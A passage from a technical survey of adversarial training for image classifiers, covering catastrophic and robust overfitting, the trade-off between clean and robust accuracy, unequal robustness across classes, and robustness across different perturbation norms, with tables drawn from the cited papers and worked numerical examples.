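The best single-step methods now come within half a point of PGD training with less than half the compute, and N-FGSM nearly matches GradAlign in a third of the time. The random-start results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint from each run that did best on a separate validation set, so these figures understate how much worse the final weights would be after a collapse.

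Chao Pan examined the collapse more closely in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). Pan retrained a network with plain single steps, saving its weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

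Pan also measured the training loss and the robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, so gradient descent on that loss would do almost nothing to move the weights back. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the direction of the training attack drifted away from that of PGD, but measurements taken once per epoch missed this warning. A weak test would have missed the collapse too, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

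Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops by more than a set amount. The reset is added to a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. The networks trained with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training with weight averaging.

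Pan attributes the drift to random noise in the weight updates, which averaging cancels. This does not fully explain the collapse, which Pan measured in plain single-step training. Pan reports that the drift in those runs has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too, so resetting fails. It is not yet known what pushes the weights in that direction.

Two other papers offer partial answers. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that a network learns to react to regardless of the rest of the image. The pattern would be the change made by the single-step attack. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where the collapsed network classified images altered by that attack about as well as such networks classify clean ones. *Identifying and Understanding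 Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely stopped using features that several classes share. This may be a symptom of the collapse rather than a cause, since the measurements compare the network before and after it.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training doesn't normally collapse like this at the usual limits, but running it for longer can still make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It had fallen to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on the altered training images was still going down. Standard training of deep networks rarely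 shows this pattern, and practitioners usually train for as long as their computing resources allow.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline, which they called *robust overfitting*, on four datasets and for both norms:

| Dataset | l-infinity, best | l-infinity, final | l2, best | l2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
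| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

On the three smaller datasets, the perturbation limits were 8/255 for l-infinity and 128/255 (about 0.5) for l2, and the l2 networks lost less than the l-infinity networks. The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train published networks, with a limit of 4/255 for l-infinity, and the final l-infinity value varied widely from epoch to epoch.

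The result changed how people interpreted the progress since 2017. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, which researchers took as a substantial improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%, so the published figure depended on stopping early. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% against the same attack when they also used its best checkpoint. Early stopping therefore probably explains much of the nine-point lead that TRADES has over Mądry and colleagues' network on RobustBench.

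Picking the best checkpoint by its test results is a form of cheating, since nobody has the test labels in advance. Rice and colleagues checked how much this mattered by setting aside 1,000 training images and using those to choose the checkpoint. For a small network, the checkpoint chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on them.

### Remedies besides early stopping

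Rice and colleagues tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting on the same small network, and none did better than early stopping except adding data. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 44.8% with weight decay, 51.2% with a random square of each image blanked out, and 50.9% with pairs of images blended. Gentler learning-rate schedules made the decline in robust accuracy smoother but didn't prevent it, and their best checkpoints were worse. Wider networks were more robust overall but lost about as much robust accuracy towards the end of training. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

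Weight averaging, a later remedy that is already part of the modern recipe, smooths out changes to the weights late in training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, adding it to PGD training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. Both results use the best checkpoint chosen by validation, so averaging provides a benefit beyond early stopping.

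Wu and colleagues proposed *adversarial weight perturbation* in 2020. Before each update, the method shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss on the altered images. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, then applies that gradient to the original ones. In effect it attacks the weights as well as the pixels:

min over θ, max over ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖θ‖, of the adversarial loss at θ + v

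Here v is the shift and γ is a small constant. Training under this objective favours weights around which the loss is flat, because in a narrow minimum, shifting the weights would raise the loss sharply. The hope is that performance carries over better from training images to test images when the loss is flat.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it. Adding training data works better. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the best checkpoint came at about epoch 86 of 400 without generated images, but at the end of training with 20 million of them.

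### What causes robust overfitting

That result is the best evidence for the simplest explanation, a shortage of data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) traces this explanation to theoretical work from 2018, which concluded that learning a robust classifier requires more examples than learning an accurate one. But a shortage of data doesn't explain what goes wrong in the network, or why the decline starts when the learning rate drops.

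Another explanation for the slow decline is that the network memorises training images that it cannot classify robustly in any general way. A third is that late training ends in sharp regions of the loss, which is why some methods perturb the weights. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the slow decline to gradual forgetting of features that classes share, extending its account of the sudden collapse. These explanations are compatible with one another and with a shortage of data.

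*Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) defines an image's vulnerability as the amount by which an attack raises its loss. If the loss is roughly linear within the perturbation limit ε, adversarial training minimises the clean loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all images. That sum can shrink even if some images become more vulnerable. For example, if two images each contribute 1 to the sum, a training step that changes their contributions to 1.5 and 0.3 lowers the total from 2 to 1.8 but makes the first image easier to attack. Li and Spratling call this the *robust shortcut*.

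They found the expected unevenness on CIFAR-10. As training went on, the most vulnerable tenth of the training images became more vulnerable and the least vulnerable tenth became less so. At the most robust checkpoint, an attack within the limit succeeded on about 20% of the training images, and about 5% could be attacked successfully with only a third of the limit. About half of the images withstood attacks at twice the limit. For about 14%, no change along the direction of the attack altered the model's answer, even at about thirty times the limit.

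To connect this with overfitting, Li and Spratling fine-tuned a trained network with a penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The penalty was the squared distance between the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions of each image. A stronger penalty made vulnerability more even and raised robust accuracy on test images, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

This result is suggestive, but a penalty that keeps outputs stable under attack could improve test robustness directly, whether or not unevenness was the problem. Applying the same total penalty to randomly chosen images would be a cleaner test.

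Li and Spratling's full method combines such a penalty with adversarial weight perturbation and strengthens both for the more vulnerable images. This conflicts with the popular practice of using larger perturbations on images that are hard to attack. If Li and Spratling are right, training already puts too much emphasis on those images.

### When attacker and defender go round in circles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat adversarial training as a game between two players. The attacker changes each image to raise the loss, and the defender chooses a classifier to lower it. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. In the simplest version of training, the players take turns, each making the best response to the other's last move. Balcan and colleagues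 proved that this process can fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

The setting has two classes, +1 and −1, and features that are independent once the class is known. Each feature has an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other. The l-infinity attack can change each feature by up to ε. A feature counts as non-robust if |μ| is no larger than ε, because the attacker can then erase or reverse the difference between the class averages.

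Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.02. A defender who trains on clean data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then subtracts 0.02 in class +1 and adds 0.02 in class −1, which moves the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. The best classifier for the altered data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker now reverses the shift, the averages become 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues showed that the weight of a non-robust feature never has the same sign two rounds in a row. If there are enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

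The game does have equilibria, and they all share the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. To sustain an equilibrium, the attacker must shift the feature in the example by exactly 0.01, which makes both averages zero and the feature useless to the defender.

Alternating play misses this equilibrium because the attacker has no reason to choose that shift when the feature's weight is zero and changing it does no damage. The attack formula that Balcan and colleagues use leaves a zero-weight feature unaltered. The feature then has its original averages again, so the defender starts using it again. The players would therefore leave the equilibrium even if they started there.

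For a linear classifier there is an easy way out. The worst change has an exact formula, so the defender can put it into the loss and minimise

E [ max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

The direct method follows the approach Goodfellow and colleagues took with logistic regression, but with a different loss. Minimising that loss gives the non-robust features zero weight. Balcan and colleagues tested both alternating training and the direct method on artificial data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust ones. Alternating training gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the direct method gave 70% for both. On MNIST zeros and ones at ε = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the direct method.

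How far this carries over to deep networks depends on how much the defender changes the classifier in each round. In the MNIST experiment, the defender took five gradient steps before the attacker moved again. With one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternating training lost about 10 points with two steps per round and almost 20 with three.

Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, but Danskin's theorem predicts it. If training recomputes the attack before every small step, each step follows the gradient of the worst-case loss, as in the direct method. PGD training of deep networks also makes one small update per attack, so it isn't the procedure that their theorem shows can fail. The result is better read as a warning against fitting a classifier closely to a fixed set of adversarial examples.

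The linear model also simplifies the attack. Its worst change is the same for every image in a class, so a single move can reverse a feature for the whole class. In a deep network, the worst change differs from image to image. Balcan and colleagues did not test deep networks, and they note that neither player finds an exact best reply in practice. The counterexample of Latorre and colleagues is closer to real training because it needs only a single small step.

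## The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs and on some classes

Adversarial training usually costs some clean accuracy even when nothing goes wrong during training. Bunzel measured the cost by comparing 186 models from RobustBench with standard networks. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in points:

| Benchmark | Robust models | Behind a standard network of the same or similar design | Behind the best standard network |
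|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The comparison with a similar design better isolates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used one for a related design instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the other gaps change by about half a point or less. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity list were trained on additional data, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is.

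The gap has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. A ConvNeXt-L in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* has 78.8% clean accuracy and 60.1% under AutoAttack.

With very little training data, adversarial training can improve clean accuracy instead of reducing it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found this when they trained networks on subsets of different sizes, and the improvement was clearest on MNIST. As they added images, standard training overtook adversarial training. They concluded that the loss of accuracy might be unavoidable, and built a simple model to show how it could arise.

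### A setting where no classifier can have both

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- the strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 in class +1 is three standard deviations above zero. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

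An l-infinity attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the other class, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p, with or without the attack.

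Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

This is because some attacked inputs are indistinguishable from some clean ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features look like class −1. On clean data, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which has a 5% chance. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which has a 95% chance. If the classifier answers −1, it is right about the clean input and wrong about the attacked one, and answering +1 reverses this. The attacked case is 19 times as common, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the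 clean error rate. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using the strong feature alone.

More training data would not help here, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. It is still unknown whether photographs resemble this model.

### Evidence that images contain such features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns that attacks exploit are useful for classifying ordinary images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class at random, used l2 PGD with a limit of 0.5 to make a standard network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the altered image with it. A picture of a frog might look almost unchanged but now be labelled "truck".

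The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images, compared with about 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, the figure was 87.9%. The network must have learned from the tiny changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in real trucks. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features*.

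One objection is that the changes might also contain a little of what people recognise in a truck. Ilyas and colleagues addressed most of this objection with a second version of the experiment, in which they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so that all frogs were labelled, say, horses. A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to label frogs as horses and would fail on the original test images. Accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images was still 43.7%. When they generated the changes with an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell to 5.8%.

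They also tried to remove the non-robust features. Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original training image. Standard training on these substitutes gave a network with some robustness, although it never saw an attack:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2, 0.5 |
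|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, substitute images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

These experiments are good evidence that standard networks gain accuracy from patterns an attacker can reverse, and that a network loses something useful when it stops relying on them. They don't establish that robust features alone are insufficient for high accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which standard training learns a non-robust feature even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. They also acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit non-robust features.

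### The case that the trade-off is avoidable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images leave room for both. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
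| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Their limits for MNIST and ImageNet are lower than the usual 0.3 and 4/255, but the distances are also more than twice the usual limits.

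If every pair of classes is more than 2ε apart, assigning each image to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust. An attacker can move an image at most ε from its own class. By the triangle inequality, the image is then still more than ε from every other class, so the answer does not change. The rule's score also changes slowly between neighbouring images. Yang and colleagues say robust training should aim for this property, called *local Lipschitzness*.

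However, the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Samples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 samples, even the two closest samples from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, while ε is 0.06. The noise keeps the samples far apart, yet no classifier for that distribution is both accurate and robust. Large distances between samples therefore cannot establish whether such a classifier exists for photographs. Yang and colleagues accept that their result doesn't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they consider the separation realistic.

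Training may not find a robust classifier even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists. An algorithm can easily learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on these distributions, because the sign of one coordinate determines the label. The paper warns that these two facts do not imply that an algorithm can also learn the robust classifier.

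In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on the training images, so there was hardly any conflict between the two. On the test images, it had 83.51% clean accuracy and 43.51% robust accuracy, while the standard network had 93.81% clean accuracy. The trade-off therefore appears mostly on new images, which suggests a shortage of data or poor generalisation.

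Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped somewhat. With TRADES at β = 6 on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.83% to 93.46% and robust accuracy from 58.12% to 63.24%. On CIFAR-10, the same change added 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 points of robust accuracy. All these robust accuracies were measured with ten-step PGD, so stronger attacks would lower them.

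Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had also traced the problem to finite samples, using an artificial task on which adversarial training overfits. In 2020 they proposed *robust self-training*, which combines the clean and robust losses and can learn from unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only labelled images and found that it mainly exchanged robust accuracy for clean accuracy. At one setting, its clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher than that of PGD training, but its robust accuracy was 3.9 points lower.

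If finite data are the main cause, more data should improve both clean and robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 records fit this prediction. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues was trained on far more images than that of Mądry and colleagues, and it has higher clean and robust accuracy. It is also much larger, so the additional data may not explain all of the improvement. Still, progress so far clearly has not followed a fixed trade-off between the two accuracies.

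### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to run two networks and mix their answers. Bai (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixed the class probabilities of a standard and a robust network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, developed a version that requires no further training of either network. In both, the mixture has the form

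(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

where g(x) and h(x) are the probabilities from the standard and the robust network, and α is at least 1/2.

The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose α = 0.6 and the standard network always puts all its probability on one class. An attacker alters a frog picture so that the standard network outputs "truck". The robust network gives "frog" 0.85 and "truck" 0.10, so the mixture gives "frog" 0.51 and "truck" 0.46, which is still the right answer. On a clean truck picture, the robust network might wrongly give "frog" 0.45 and "truck" 0.40. The standard network correctly outputs "truck", so the mixture gives "truck" 0.64 and "frog" 0.27.

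In general, the robust network determines the prediction whenever the gap between its top two probabilities is at least (1 − α)/α, or 0.67 in this example. Bai and colleagues transform the robust network's scores to widen the difference between its more and less confident predictions. The transformation pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power. A small search selects its three constants along with α.

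On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. It reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. Such a gain is impossible in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because its strong feature looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The outputs of real robust networks evidently contain some information about whether a prediction is right.

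The standard network in the mixture is still a weakness. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks, many of which craft their changes on a substitute network. The top-ranked model in its comparison, a mixture of a robust and a standard network, did worse against these attacks than the other leading models. The paper attributes this to the substitutes often resembling standard networks.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, mix networks' weights instead of their answers, so only one network has to run at test time. They train one copy of a network on clean images and another on adversarial examples. A third set of weights is a running average of the two. After an initial period, both copies restart from this average at regular intervals, which stops them drifting too far apart. The paper reports a better balance between clean and adversarial accuracy than earlier methods,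 with a plain cross-entropy loss and no increase in network size.

Recent gains from changes to the training method alone can be small. In one comparison in *Robust Alignment* (2026), the paper's new method improved on the best of four other methods by less than half a percent in both clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

### Some classes lose far more than others

Average accuracies hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with standard and with PGD training, at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of every class, but the costs were very uneven:

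| Class | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cats by 23.5 points and raised robustness by 17.3 points, while on cars it lowered clean accuracy by only 4.3 points and raised robustness by 65.7. Xu and colleagues found similar differences between classes with l2 attacks, on SVHN and in a larger network.

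They explain the pattern with two classes whose features follow normal distributions, one more spread out than the other. In a one-feature example, the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2. The threshold with the fewest errors on clean data is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. An attacker with ε = 1 in effect moves the means to −1 and +1. The best threshold against this attack is +0.24, which on clean data misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 18.9% of the hard one.

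The example explains the direction of the effect but not all of it. According to the example, accuracy on the easy class should improve, but it also fell for cars and ships. The harm was also more even in relative terms than in percentage points, since the error rate roughly tripled for cats, dogs and cars. Part of the disparity may arise because the task is harder, which multiplies errors in every class.

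Xu and colleagues' remedy measures each class's errors on held-out images during training. If a class lags too far behind the average, it gives that class's clean errors more weight and increases the perturbation limit for its training images. Changing the weight alone was not enough to make a class more robust. In a test on the deer class, it reduced successful attacks but increased clean errors. On CIFAR-10, the two adjustments together raised worst-class robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5% and worst-class clean accuracy from 66.2% to 73.2%. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while average robust accuracy rose by 3.7.

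*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) presents a later method, which evens out both how often attacks succeed on each class and which classes the attacked inputs are mistaken for. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained networks as unsatisfactory.

Many real datasets are also *long-tailed*, with many images for a few classes and few for the rest. The threshold calculation suggests that adversarial training would make this imbalance worse. If both classes have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are −2 and +2, but the second class supplies only a tenth of the images, the best clean threshold misclassifies 7.3% of the rare class and 0.5% of the common one. Against an attacker with ε = 1, the best threshold moves further into the rare class, which raises that class's clean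 error to 18.4% and lowers the common class's to 0.1%. Average accuracy on a test set with the same proportions would drop by only about 0.7 points, so anyone using such a model needs to check the accuracy of each class separately.

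## Attacks outside the limit used in training

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far come from tests that use the same norm and ε as training. A real attacker may use a different norm or ε. How much protection carries over depends partly on how the set of perturbations allowed in training overlaps with the set available to the attacker.

The changes allowed under an l-infinity limit form a box, and those allowed under an l2 limit form a ball. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, the corners of the box lie far outside the ball, but the ball also extends past the sides of the box. The largest ball that fits inside the box has a radius of only 8/255, so perfect l-infinity robustness guarantees l2 robustness only up to a sixteenth of the usual l2 limit. The largest box that fits inside the ball allows each pixel value to change by about 2.3/255, so perfect l2 robustness guarantees l-infinity robustness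 up to less than a third of the usual l-infinity limit.

Tests often include a third norm, l1, which is the sum of the absolute changes. The usual l1 limit on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to switch twelve pixel values from 0 to 1. The linear classifier from earlier, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, helps to show which norms conflict. The table compares it with a classifier that uses only 31 pixel values but has weights of ±0.1:

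| Largest shift in the score | 3,072 weights of ±0.01 | 31 weights of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity attack, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| l2 attack, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| l1 attack, 12 | 0.12 | 1.20 |

A classifier with many small weights is more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks, and one with a few large weights is more vulnerable to l1 attacks. Training against l-infinity attacks favours the second classifier, which is ten times as vulnerable to l1 attacks as the first. Both are equally vulnerable to the l2 attack.

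### Measured transfer between norms

Trained networks show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 against each norm separately. The last column gives *union accuracy*, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | Union |
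|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

Under l2 attacks, the network trained for l-infinity was 9 points less accurate than the network trained for l2. Under l-infinity attacks, the l2 network was 21 points less accurate than the l-infinity network, probably because the corners of the l-infinity box lie far outside the l2 ball. More l-infinity robustness did little to protect against l1 attacks. A much larger l-infinity network, trained with extra data, reached 65.6% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 66.9% under l2 attacks, but only 8.1% under l1 attacks.

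On ImageNet, how well l-infinity training protected against l2 attacks also varied with the architecture. A ResNet-50 had 29.8% accuracy under the l-infinity attacks used in training and 17.7% under l2 attacks with a limit of 2. XCiT-S, a vision transformer (a design that processes an image as a set of patches), had 41.7% and 45.3%, respectively. Both models had almost no robustness to l1 attacks with a limit of 255.

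### Larger and smaller ε

Changing ε within the same norm does less damage. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five l-infinity limits and tested each network with 20-step PGD:

| Limit in training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
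| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Robustness declines gradually beyond the training limit. Even the network trained at 1/255 kept 20.50% accuracy at eight times that limit. Hou and Liu describe the networks as specialised for their own limits, but the specialisation is asymmetric. The network trained at 8/255 did as well against attacks at 4/255 as the network trained at 4/255. Training with too large a limit mainly reduces accuracy on clean and barely altered images.

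Their remedy varies ε during training and feeds it to the network as an additional input that rescales the network's internal channels. Accuracy averaged 74.66% over five test limits from 0 to 8/255, compared with 69.79% for training at 8/255 alone. This result assumes the defender knows the attacker's ε, but the average was still 73.14% with the input fixed at 8/255. The method worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where a WideResNet had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for ordinary adversarial training at that limit.

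### A proof that two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that sometimes no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 attacks. They used the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature usually equals the label and many weak features average η in class +1 and −η in class −1. The l-infinity attacker can change every feature by 2η, and the l1 attacker can make changes whose sizes add up to 2.

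The l-infinity attacker reverses the weak features, as before. The l1 attacker uses its whole limit on the strong feature and flips it from +1 to −1 or back. After the l1 attack, inputs from class +1 usually have a strong feature of −1, and their weak features average +η. Inputs from class −1 have exactly the same distribution after the l-infinity attack, so a classifier that labels some fraction of one group correctly mislabels the same fraction of the other. The same is true with the classes swapped, so the error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

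Each attack is easy to resist on its own. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the l-infinity attack, and one that adds up only the weak features resists the l1 attack. With the earlier 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, that sum averages 300 in class +1, and an l1 attacker can lower it by only 2. The theorem does not cover l-infinity against l2, although Tramèr and Boneh cite other work that found a conflict between those norms for data on two concentric spheres. As with the accuracy trade-off, it is unknown how closely photographs resemble such models.

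### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh also proposed two ways to train one network against several attacks. Both run every attack on every training image. The "max" strategy then trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, while the "average" strategy trains on all of them. The computation needed for either strategy grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 and an l1 limit of about 7.8, a network trained only against l-infinity attacks had 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against l1 attacks had 66.2% under those. A single network facing both types could therefore be expected to reach at most 66.2%. The "max" strategy reached 61.1% and the "average" strategy 59.4%. Both of these networks had 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall arises in generalising to new images.

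On MNIST, networks also trained against l2 attacks had only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking. They learned the same kind of threshold filters as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. An l2 or l1 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD doesn't find the change. The attack used during training failed for the same reason, so training never corrected the weakness, and only gradient-free attacks revealed it.

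Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the separate attacks into one, called *multi steepest descent*. At each iteration, it computes the gradient once and tries an l-infinity, an l2 and an l1 step. It projects each result into the permitted set for that norm and continues from the one with the highest loss, so a single attack can switch norms between iterations. Union accuracy was 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.1% for the "max" strategy, and 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for "average" and 34.9% for "max".

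Multi steepest descent's advantage over "max" on CIFAR-10 disappeared in a later comparison by Croce and Hein (43.9% against 44.0% for "max"). Maini and colleagues had found "max" hard to tune, which may explain why their figure for it was lower.

### Leaving out the l2 attack

Croce and Hein cut the cost by training only on l-infinity and l1 attacks. For a linear classifier, resisting those two is enough to resist l2 attacks as well. Suppose neither attack can overcome a margin of m. Then ε₁ · max|wᵢ| and ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ| are both smaller than m, where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two limits. Since

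Σwᵢ² ≤ max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ|

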